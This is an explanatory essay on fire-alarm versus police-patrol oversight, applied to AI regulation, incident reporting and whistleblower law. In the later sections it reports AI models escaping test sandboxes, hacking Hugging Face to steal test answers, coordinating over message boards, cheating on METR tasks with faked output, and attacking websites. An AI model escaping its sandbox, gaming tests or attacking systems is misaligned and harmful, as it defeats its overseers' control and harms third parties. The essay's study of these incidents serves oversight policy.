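# The fire alarm metaphor for AI and other technologies: how early warning shapes regulatory response

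## Where the metaphor of police patrols and fire alarms comes from

A legislature that hands work to a government agency needs a way to check whether the agency is doing it properly. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature itself looks for violations through inspections, audits or hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and channels that let others detect and report violations. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced both terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 article on the US Congress. They argued that Congress relies mainly on fire alarms and has sensible reasons for doing so.

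The terms have since travelled well beyond Congress. The political scientist Sarah Kreps and others apply them to new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), where the metaphor suggests that timely warning could do much of the work of heavy rules written in advance. That is a bigger claim than the one McCubbins and Schwartz made. (Writers on AI also use "fire alarm" in a separate sense, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a signal that makes it socially acceptable to be concerned.)

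### Why legislatures delegate

Statutes rarely settle the details. A law can require food to be safe, but someone has to decide how much of a given preservative is too much, and revise the limit when the evidence changes. Members of Congress have neither the time nor the training for thousands of such decisions, so they leave them to agencies. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, a later restatement of his views, McCubbins compares this to visiting a doctor. The patient gains from someone else's expertise, and the doctor may pass part of the job to a specialist. In the standard terms, Congress is the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the agency is the agent, the party that carries it out.

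The expertise that makes an agent useful also makes it hard to check. According to McCubbins, the principal loses out when three conditions are all met: the agent can act without asking first, the two have conflicting interests, and the principal has no effective way to reverse the decision afterwards. Congress has trouble reversing an agency's decisions because it normally has to get a new law through both chambers and past the president. An agency can therefore often preserve its policy with the support of just one of the three.

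The sociologist Max Weber thought this was very bad for democratic control. As Lupia and McCubbins summarise his view in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), bureaucracies protect their position by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and a legislature that delegates to them has in effect abdicated. Lupia and McCubbins don't accept that delegation amounts to abdication, because a legislator doesn't have to know everything the agency knows. In *Who Controls?* (1994), they argue that she won't end up worse off than under the existing policy if the agent would propose her preferred policy anyway, or if she knows enough to tell whether the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy. Telling the two apart takes far less knowledge than mastering tax law or toxicology.

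A legislator can learn what an agency is doing by monitoring it directly, asking the agency, or listening to an informed third party. Direct monitoring takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save, and the agency may prefer not to share what it knows. The third party may have reasons to mislead her, which is why Lupia and McCubbins doubt that legislators can always learn from an alarm. Still, outsiders are her only remaining source if monitoring takes too much time and the agency won't share information.

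### The charge that Congress had stopped watching

The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 formally committed Congress to something closer to a patrol. It directed committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carried out the laws (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). Congress looked idle by that standard. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) name Bibby, Lowi and Ogul, writing between 1968 and 1976, as sources of the belief that committees were unwilling to monitor agencies.

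McCubbins and Schwartz challenged three of the explanations scholars had offered for Congress's supposed neglect of oversight, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose archivist does not vouch for their accuracy. The first, which Theodore Lowi argues in *The End of Liberalism*, is that policy had become too complex for Congress to follow what its experts were doing. The second is that Congress deliberately held back to keep administration out of politics, in the public interest. The third is that Congress was so decentralised that no oversight body was strong enough for the job. All three explanations assume that the neglect was real.

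Two years before the fire-alarm article, Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, questioned whether Congress was neglecting oversight at all. Critics pointed to rare hearings, perfunctory reviews of budgets and appointments, and members who knew little about the agencies they oversaw. Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in firm control would look much the same, because agencies that know Congress can punish them do what it wants, and it seldom has to hold a hearing.

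Their test case was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency that many people in 1979 regarded as out of control. Congress held hostile hearings that year and later halted several of the commission's projects, including a proposed rule on advertising to children. Weingast and Moran found that the membership of the Senate subcommittee in charge had changed, whereas the usual explanation was that a negligent Congress had finally started paying attention. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell from 46 to 38. From 1964 to 1976, the more liberal the subcommittee was by those ratings, the larger the share of the commission's cases that fell under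 newer consumer laws such as the Truth-in-Lending Act. So the commission had been doing roughly what the subcommittee wanted before the membership changed.

Weingast and Moran acknowledged that they had studied only one agency, and a correlation between ratings and caseloads can't show exactly how the influence worked. But it does undermine the inference that Congress lacks control because it holds few hearings. A threat of punishment only works if Congress notices misbehaviour, and Weingast and Moran said little about how it would, beyond informal monitoring by congressional staff.

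### The 1984 argument

McCubbins and Schwartz filled that gap with the fire alarm. Their argument rests on three assumptions, which Magazinnik sets out as follows in the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

The technological assumption is that Congress has two methods of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, in the 1984 wording that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities", hoping to catch violations and discourage them. This work is centralised, active and expensive, and includes reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. The annual budget hearings of the appropriations subcommittees are a typical example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress instead creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse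 agencies of departing from Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

The motivational assumption is that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and try to avoid blame. The institutional assumption is that executive agencies act as agents of Congress.

McCubbins and Schwartz drew two conclusions from these. The first is that legislators will prefer alarms to patrols. A member on patrol can spend weeks on an agency and find nothing, or find a violation that no voter cares about. A member who waits for complaints knows that the trouble matters to somebody and can take credit for fixing it, while interest groups do most of the watching. The second is that Congress will not neglect oversight, because alarms take legislators little effort and bring them political rewards. Critics mistook Congress's reliance on alarms for neglect because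 this kind of oversight involves little visible work.

McCubbins adds that alarms are probably also better at keeping agencies in line, because each complaint comes with a specific target for reward or punishment. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises the original claim as saying that the mere prospect of an alarm will deter some agency drift.

The Congressional Research Service uses the Veterans Health Administration scandal of 2014 as its example of an alarm. CNN, other outlets and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that some facilities had long waiting lists and that veterans had died while on them. Congress then investigated and passed a law. The example doesn't fit the definition neatly, because an inspector general's job is to audit a department, so part of the alarm that reached Congress came from another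 official's patrol.

The argument that Congress prefers fire alarms to police patrols has held up reasonably well. McCubbins cites later research that found fire-alarm oversight to be the most common kind. But patrols continued, and MacDonald and McGrath point to studies since 1990 showing that committees put considerable resources into monitoring agencies. The assumption that agencies simply act as agents of Congress has also drawn criticism. Magazinnik contrasts it with the work of Rachel Potter, who sees the relationship as less hierarchical. In her account, Congress imposes procedures and agencies learn to use them for their own ends.

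The conclusion that oversight is not neglected means that legislators' interests are well guarded, not necessarily the public's. McCubbins writes that members of Congress don't suffer politically if the groups that take part in an agency's proceedings are unrepresentative, because scattered groups that don't take part are unlikely to become an electoral force. So a harm whose victims are unorganised, or don't know they are victims, might set off no alarm even when the system works as the theory predicts.

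### What the alarm consists of

The metaphor makes an alarm sound like a single loud event. In the 1984 account it is closer to the wiring. Magazinnik lists three components: access to information, standing to challenge administrative decisions in court, and help for groups to act collectively. (Standing is the legal right to bring a particular case.)

Much of the information comes from procedures required by the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed in the same year that it promised continuous watchfulness. As McCubbins describes the rules, an agency must announce in advance that it is considering an issue, invite comments, let interested parties take part, connect its decision to the evidence before it, and keep a public record of its members' votes. These steps give outsiders a chance to see what the agency is likely to do and to call their representatives before the decision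 is final.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 illustrates how much force a procedural right, such as standing to sue, can have when a motivated group holds it. The act required agencies to write environmental impact statements for proposed projects, which gave environmental groups both early information and grounds to sue. In 1971 a court applied the requirement to the Atomic Energy Commission's approval of nuclear plants. McCubbins credits the act with effectively halting construction of new plants, noting that utilities ordered none between 1978 and 1985 and that every project planned after 1974 was cancelled. That probably gives the act too much credit, since construction costs were also rising, electricity demand was growing more slowly, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened in the same period.

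A legislature can help poorly funded groups organise by paying for them to take part in an agency's proceedings. If it doesn't, elaborate procedures favour whoever can afford lawyers. Bawn notes that Congress can lower the cost of access for the groups it chooses to help. Who gets to sound the alarm is therefore partly a political choice that legislators make when they write the statute.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the outsiders sentinels, a useful word for anyone placed to notice a danger and raise a warning. They describe an alarm as a notice of bad performance that comes "free or nearly free to the boss". It is free to the boss only because the sentinel bears the burden of raising it, in time, legal fees or risk, and because an earlier legislature bore the political burden of passing the law. The procedures that let sentinels raise an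 alarm also don't respond to it. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that such procedures may reduce how often legislators have to intervene in agency decisions, but do not remove the need.

### Watching agencies and regulating industry

McCubbins and Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to find out whether an agency is enforcing existing rules as intended. They did not ask whether industry needs rules in the first place.

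The rules on industry that matter most here are prior regulation, which means binding requirements that apply before harm occurs, such as licensing, testing or approval. Under American drug law, the standard example, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress could oversee the Food and Drug Administration, which decides on approvals, by patrol, with regular hearings and audits, or it could rely on alarms and wait for patients and manufacturers to complain. The company has to prove its case to the agency either way, so preferring alarms to patrols gives no reason to drop the approval requirement.

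McCubbins compares drugs with industrial chemicals, for which Congress made the opposite choice. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, a company could sell a new chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency proved it hazardous. He reports that the agency had not managed to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority, apart from those that posed an imminent risk. (Congress tightened the act in 2016.) He also notes that few new drugs reached the American market compared with other countries, so the stricter rule had a drawback too. The two regimes differ in who has to prove what, and when. Under the chemicals rule, a warning without proof left the product on sale.

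The later claim, that warnings can replace rules on industry, substitutes a private company for the agency in the original argument and prior regulation for the patrol. The 1984 reasoning doesn't cover either change, though neither is obviously wrong. Congress does not give a company its task or set its budget. The Administrative Procedure Act lets outsiders see an agency's plans and object to them in time, but it does not require a company to announce a new product in advance or answer comments on it. For sentinels to have comparable rights against a company, a legislature would usually have to enact those rights first, which is itself a form of prior regulation.

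## How the metaphor was carried over to new technologies

In *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, Kreps (2024) applied the fire alarm metaphor to technology companies, putting them in the place that McCubbins and Schwartz had given to agencies. By the spring of 2024 the European Union had agreed on an AI law and the US Congress had not, and critics said that Congress was falling behind. Kreps replied that they expected the wrong thing of Congress, because it lacks the knowledge and the motive to write technology law, and that other people restrain the companies in the meantime. She therefore thought that the lack of new laws "isn't necessarily a cause for concern", though she still saw a use for congressional hearings and did not say that warnings can replace every rule.

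### Why Congress rarely writes technology law

Kreps first argues that members of Congress would find it hard to legislate wisely because few have technical expertise. At a House hearing on quantum technology, Representative Adam Kinzinger told a witness that he could understand about half of what the witness said. Only 7 percent of the members who sat in Congress from 2017 to 2019 reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Even if she is right, Congress can delegate what its members don't understand, as it did with drug approvals.

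Kreps's point about incentives comes from the 1984 argument. Members of Congress act when voters complain, and voters rarely complain about technology. She notes that when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, they have put the economy first for two decades, followed by concerns such as government, the Iraq war, COVID-19 and immigration, none of them about technology. That may be changing. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes voters in New Jersey asking their representative about self-improving machines taking over the world. Voters may be silent because they see no serious harm, or because they can't tell whether there is any. Kreps thinks the public lacks the expertise to judge scientific risks. If she is right, public silence can explain why Congress does nothing without showing that no action is needed.

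She also thinks Congress often doesn't need to act, because old laws cover new technologies. Courts use the four-factor fair use test in the Copyright Act of 1976 to decide whether companies may train AI on other people's writing. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 still governs how social media companies moderate posts, although social media barely existed when Congress passed it. She makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because no existing law fitted them. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave civilians control of the weapons and created the Atomic Energy Commission to manage the technology.

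Whether an old law applies to a new technology can depend on what a judge thinks the technology resembles. *AI is Like…*, a literature review, gives the example of Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend that protection to a chatbot's maker if it likened the chatbot to a search engine, but could hold the maker liable if it saw the chatbot as producing its own content. The comparison also affects the force of early warnings, because a company with immunity has less to fear from complaints.

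The nuclear exception is also her only case that resembles the system McCubbins and Schwartz described. The 1946 act gave an agency a task, and outsiders could later take that agency to court.

### Who restrains companies instead

If Congress stays out, Kreps expects four groups to keep companies in check. Users try new products and complain about them. Investors can put pressure on a company when the public turns against it. Specialist journalists find problems and explain them to the public and legislators. Developers can restrain themselves, or leave, as several OpenAI employees did in 2021 when they founded Anthropic with a stronger focus on safety. She concedes that cynics could dismiss such efforts as virtue signalling, and that competition sometimes pushes companies to release products too early.

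Kreps's most detailed example is Beacon, a Facebook feature that told people's friends what they had been doing on other websites. Facebook (2007) launched it on 6 November 2007 with 44 partner sites. If a member rented a film from Blockbuster's site, Facebook announced the title to all of the member's friends. Beacon had an opt-out that was easy to miss, although Kreps writes that it had none. In *Marek v. Lane*, Chief Justice Roberts (2013) described the opt-out as an icon in a pop-up window that appeared for about ten seconds.

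Users complained that Beacon was showing their friends things they had meant to keep private. The campaign group MoveOn started a petition on 20 November, and more than 50,000 people signed it in nine days, according to eWeek's *Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon*. By the end of the month Facebook had agreed to ask for permission before publishing anything. A week later it let users turn Beacon off completely, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised, writing in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) that the company "took too long to decide on the right solution". Facebook still acted much faster than any legislature would have.

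Kreps credits Stefan Berteau, a security researcher, with uncovering Beacon and starting the movement against it, but the dates don't fit. When Consumerist's *Facebook's Beacon Even Sneakier Than Originally Thought* (2007) reported his findings on 3 December, the petition was almost two weeks old and Facebook had already made its first concession. Users had spotted the visible part of the problem themselves, but Berteau found a part that ordinary users could not have noticed. ABC News' *Experts to Facebook* explained that, in his tests, Beacon sent Facebook information even about people who had logged off and declined to share it. When Facebook introduced the off switch a few days later, it promised not to store such information about anyone who used it.

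Kreps also says that none of this happened within a legislative or regulatory framework. No agency took action, but the law did matter. In August 2008, nineteen people sued Facebook and its partners. Judge Hug (2012), in *Lane v. Facebook*, lists the federal laws they relied on, which dated from 1986 and 1988 and included one that protects video rental records. Settlement talks stalled over whether Facebook would end Beacon permanently, and in 2009 it agreed to do so. The case supports Kreps's view that old laws can cover new technologies, but it also shows that the users could sue because Congress had given them that right two decades earlier. The old laws did not fit the case closely, and the trial court thought that the plaintiffs' novel legal theories weakened it.

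Kreps also gives the example of Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange that stopped letting customers withdraw their money in 2014. She writes that one customer took the story to the *Wall Street Journal* and to CoinDesk, then a new outlet covering cryptocurrency. In her account, the press attention eventually forced the owner to admit that hackers had attacked the exchange and the Bitcoin was gone. She credits the coverage with prompting exchanges to improve their security.

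In the AI example, early users of Google's Gemini found that it generated historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. Google took the image generator offline, and co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company had "messed up", mostly because it had not tested the product thoroughly.

### Whether the alarms came in time

In all three cases, people raised the alarm after the harm had begun. Beacon had already published purchases, Mt. Gox's customers had lost their Bitcoin, and Gemini had produced the images. The cases are therefore evidence of quick correction rather than early warning. They still fit McCubbins and Schwartz's description of fire alarms, which people often raise after a violation has happened.

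Quick correction is good enough when the harm is small or easy to reverse. Google could withdraw a bad image generator with little harm to anyone else. Facebook could stop publishing users' purchases but could not undo the disclosures it had already made. The alarm at Mt. Gox came too late to protect the customers who raised it, though it benefited people who later used safer exchanges. Brin's explanation also suggests that more testing before release would have caught Gemini's problem and made an alarm unnecessary.

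The essay could only include harms that somebody reported, so its three examples can't show how often alarms fail. Kreps also mentions a harm on a different scale, foreign interference in elections through social media, which she attributes to developers innovating too aggressively or naively. She doesn't discuss why users, journalists and investors failed to prevent it.

### What changes when the public watches a company

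The 1984 argument relied on a set of legal arrangements that mostly don't exist for companies.

| | Congress overseeing an agency | The public overseeing a company |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | The statute that gives the agency its task | Users' expectations, and any older law that applies |
| What outsiders can see | Advance notice of decisions and a public record | What the product reveals, or what testers and journalists find |
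| What outsiders can do | Comment, sue, or complain to Congress | Complain, leave, publish, or sue if an older law allows it |
| Who responds | Congress, a court or the agency | Usually the company itself |
| Main penalty | New laws, budget cuts or a reversal in court | Loss of users, advertisers and reputation |

The most important change seems to me to be in who responds. In the 1984 version, as Kreps quotes it, Congress "places fire-alarm boxes on street corners, builds neighborhood fire houses" and sometimes sends its own fire engine. An agency that ignores a complaint may have to answer to someone with power over it. In the Beacon case, the complaints went mainly to Facebook, which decided how much to change until the lawsuit.

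Kreps relies on market pressure to make companies respond. In her account, advertisers withdrew their support from Beacon and users organised against it. Such pressure works best when the people harmed are customers who know about the harm and can leave. But according to Roberts, Beacon also sent Facebook information about people who used the partner sites and were not Facebook members. They had no account to close and no Facebook friends who might have alerted them, and the settlement covered only members.

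Even the class members got little from the settlement. Facebook identified 3.66 million people in the class and paid $9.5 million. About $3 million of that covered lawyers' fees, costs and payments to the people who had sued. The remaining $6.5 million, less than $2 per class member, went to a new foundation for online privacy. Kreps calls the foundation independent, but Hug notes that one of its first three directors was Facebook's own director of public policy. Roberts added that the settlement did not stop Facebook from bringing back the same program under another name. Facebook later named a conference room after Beacon as a caution to staff, according to Digiday's *‘Reinventing advertising’*.

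Damage to a company's reputation is a weaker penalty than it seems. Kreps cites a 2019 poll in which 60 percent of respondents said they did not trust Facebook at all, and treats it as a sign of social pressure on the company. Facebook's revenue still grew by more than a quarter that year. People can keep using a service they distrust, especially if their friends use it.

Kreps has since acknowledged that competition also limits what cautious developers can achieve. In a 2026 interview with The Progress Network, *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*, she compares two disputes over military AI. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, after about 3,000 employees objected. She says it could do so because no other company was ready to step in. When Anthropic objected to how the Pentagon might use its models, OpenAI offered to do the work instead. Employees and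 developers can still raise a warning when a competitor is willing to take the work, but a company that acts on it may lose the contract.

### The five-stage cycle

Kreps (2027), in *Harnessing Disruption*, applies her ideas to nuclear weapons, social media, cryptocurrency, commercial space and AI. The publisher's summary describes a cycle of five stages:

1. emergence
2. early warnings
3. crisis
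4. agenda-setting
5. institutional response

In this cycle, the problem reaches the political agenda only after a crisis, even though warnings came before it. If technologies usually follow this cycle, then people usually raise warnings in time, but institutions usually fail to act on them until something goes wrong. According to the book's abstract, Kreps argues that policymakers and citizens who recognise their place in the cycle can act "before damage is irreversible".

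Nuclear weapons are her example of a successful response, since governments eventually agreed on arms control. But in the interview with The Progress Network she recalls that many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb opposed using it on Japan, and that the government took the decision out of their hands. The people best placed to warn about the technology had done so, but their warning did not prevent its use, and the Atomic Energy Act came a year after Hiroshima.

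Kreps takes a darker view of social media in her book than in her 2024 essay. In the essay, she wrote that the Communications Decency Act had proved preferable to any alternative, and she used social media to show that old laws can cope. In the book's abstract, she lists social media as a case where responses come too late or fail altogether. Both views can be true if every available law would have been worse, but then it is harder to be relaxed about the lack of a new one.

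She also thinks some warnings work so well that the danger never arrives. When The Progress Network's host asks about drones in the interview, she says she used to expect people to use them for assassinations at home. That hasn't happened on any scale she knows of. One explanation is that frightening predictions provoke resistance, which slows a technology down. Another is that assassins have easier methods. She admits it is hard to tell such explanations apart. This is also a problem for the cycle, because a technology whose early warnings succeeded would have no crisis and so might never appear in a book about disruption.

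She also sees risks in acting early. She told The Progress Network that the EU's AI Act now largely looks premature, because the worst fears have not come true and Europe has fallen far behind in AI. Europe's lag is weak evidence against the act, since Europe was already well behind the United States before most of the act's rules applied.

### A danger without a clear threshold

Nuclear strategists use the word "firebreaks" for the barriers that keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. Some are practical, such as keeping nuclear and conventional forces apart, and some are psychological, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Kreps argues that these barriers could develop because nuclear weapons are plainly different from conventional ones. With AI, by contrast, nobody can say when a machine becomes intelligent, or agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, so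 "there are no clear thresholds that regulators could apply".

That is too strong if taken literally. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had already told developers to report on any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Regulators can set a computing threshold without first defining intelligence. But computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and Kreps is right that no agreed line separates a useful tool from one that is too dangerous to build.

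She argues that this makes it harder to write rules in advance. It also makes it harder to raise an alarm. Someone who objects to an agency's decision can compare it with the statute, and Beacon's users could tell something was wrong because their friends could see what they had bought. An employee who watches a model become slightly more capable with each round of training has neither kind of evidence, and may not know when to speak up. The people who hear the warning may not know whether it calls for action.

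### How the metaphor can steer policy

Talking about AI in terms of fire alarms makes it easy to assume that dangers from AI are like fires, which are easy to recognise and which almost everyone agrees someone should put out. *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes how they can influence which problems reach the political agenda and which solutions look natural. For example, the US military spent years describing the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. This helped expand its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

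A metaphor can shift opinions somewhat, but its effect is limited. In a 2011 experiment that the review discusses, people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to favour tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Both groups still preferred law enforcement, but the virus group did so by a smaller margin.

The review also warns that choosing one analogy can hide the alternatives. The metaphor came as a pair, patrols and alarms, so anyone who applies it to AI companies will naturally compare government inspections with outside complaints, and may conclude that complaints are cheaper. But cities with fire alarms also have building codes, which set requirements before anyone moves in. The equivalent for AI would be prior regulation, such as compulsory testing before release, which neither patrols nor alarms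 bring to mind.

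## Who can raise a warning about AI, and through which channels

An alarm depends on someone who can see the danger and has somewhere to report it. With AI, the people best placed to see danger work at the companies that build the models, and they also have the most to lose by speaking. People outside the companies can speak more freely but have only the information that reaches them.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited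 a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

### Users and bystanders

Chatbot users can complain at almost no risk to themselves, as Gemini's early users did, and they may well be the first to notice when a released product misbehaves. But they see little besides the chatbot's answers, and can't see what a company's models do in internal tests, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

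The first warning in that case came from the victim, Hugging Face. It detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED. Companies already watch for break-ins, so an outsider could recognise this harm, but Hugging Face couldn't tell the public whose models had caused it.

In California, anyone who suspects a serious AI incident can report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports. Cal OES set up the portal under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 says the office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. Anyone filing a report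 must also explain why the event counts as a "critical safety incident", a legal term with a narrow definition that few users will know.

A member of the public who gets no answer has little recourse under the act, because only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. New York's equivalent law will also let the public file reports, but IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that it gives private citizens no right to sue either. Both laws differ greatly from the 1984 account, in which outsiders' standing to go to court was one of the main components of the alarm. The European Union's AI Act gives the public somewhat more recourse, since Article 85 lets anyone who believes a company has broken the act complain to the national authority that supervises the market.

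### Journalists and outside researchers

Journalists can bring a warning to far more people, but they depend on what others show them. Much of the coverage of the Hugging Face attack followed the companies' disclosures. Fortune (2026) was among the first to report OpenAI's announcement, and later reported what OpenAI's staff told a security conference in Las Vegas, including that the models had worked together through message boards. Reporters sometimes publish information before a company discloses it. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

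Journalists can raise a warning by publishing it, and American law strongly protects their right to do so, but getting the facts is harder. SB 53 exempts incident reports and reports from protected employees from California's public records law, so reporters can't obtain them through public records requests. The legislature's stated reason was that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable, since a report might describe an unfixed security hole, but the exemption covers whole reports, including the harmless parts.

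Public incident databases partly make up for this. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, accepts submissions from anyone and catalogues them by event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news articles. Both rely heavily on press coverage, so they are better for finding patterns among known incidents than for discovering new ones. An event recorded only in a developer's logs will not appear in either until someone discloses it.

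Outside researchers can test a model systematically, which users and journalists usually can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena describe a model that was supposed to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. METR's finding came out a few months before the Hugging Face attack, in which models also cheated on a test, with much worse results. It was arguably an early warning in the full sense, though nobody could have predicted from it which company's systems the next cheating model would break into.

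Researchers mainly risk losing access. Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that safety research requires, and a company can close the account of someone who does it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith research, that researchers report flaws on a standard form, and that a shared system pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. Security researchers have had similar arrangements for ordinary software for years.

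Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The United States has no close counterpart to this official channel. It is about as close as AI law comes to a street-corner fire-alarm box, although only panel members can use it.

### Employees

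Employees can spot a danger before their company releases a model, because they see the test results and may know which concerns managers have dismissed. Those who raise a warning risk their jobs, their standing in a small industry and sometimes a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

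A group of current and former OpenAI employees responded the next month with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

SB 53 was partly a response to this problem. It bars developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, and from using contracts to keep that employee quiet. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the disclosures with the company's officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to how the company treated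 them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who sees something alarming while training models might not. Outside evaluators are not covered because they are not employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

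The California Legislature also limited what employees can report and to whom. They can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which in this law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Staff who aren't covered employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report a violation of law, so it may not protect a warning about a model that is dangerous but legal.

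Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own promises also breaks the law. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a promised test can therefore report a violation, even without evidence that anyone was in danger.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and reports to Congress as well as to regulators. It would also cover reports of any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security that a company had failed to address, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and workers could not sign those rights away in an employment contract. In the EU,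 the AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, and the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for them.

Many AI employees have bypassed these channels and gone public. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly over safety. A general worry about the pace of AI doesn't fit a form for reporting a specific danger or violation.

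### What developers must report

Developers see more than anyone else who might raise a warning, because they have logs of what their models did, including models that nobody outside the company has used. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No user, journalist or regulator could have carried out that search. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

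A developer that raises a warning risks lawsuits, bad publicity and closer attention from regulators. Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Mandatory reporting is meant to remove this disadvantage.

SB 53 requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, to report critical safety incidents. The definition has four branches:

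- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, or changes to or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

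A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars and involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. It needs the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Frontier developers of any size must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing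 to do so.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries are the state's only regular source of information under the law about unreleased models before an incident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, and an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, according to Davis Polk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the wording of the governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*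 (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a company could take a month to decide and still have three days to report. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois, which also has a law, define a critical safety incident identically.

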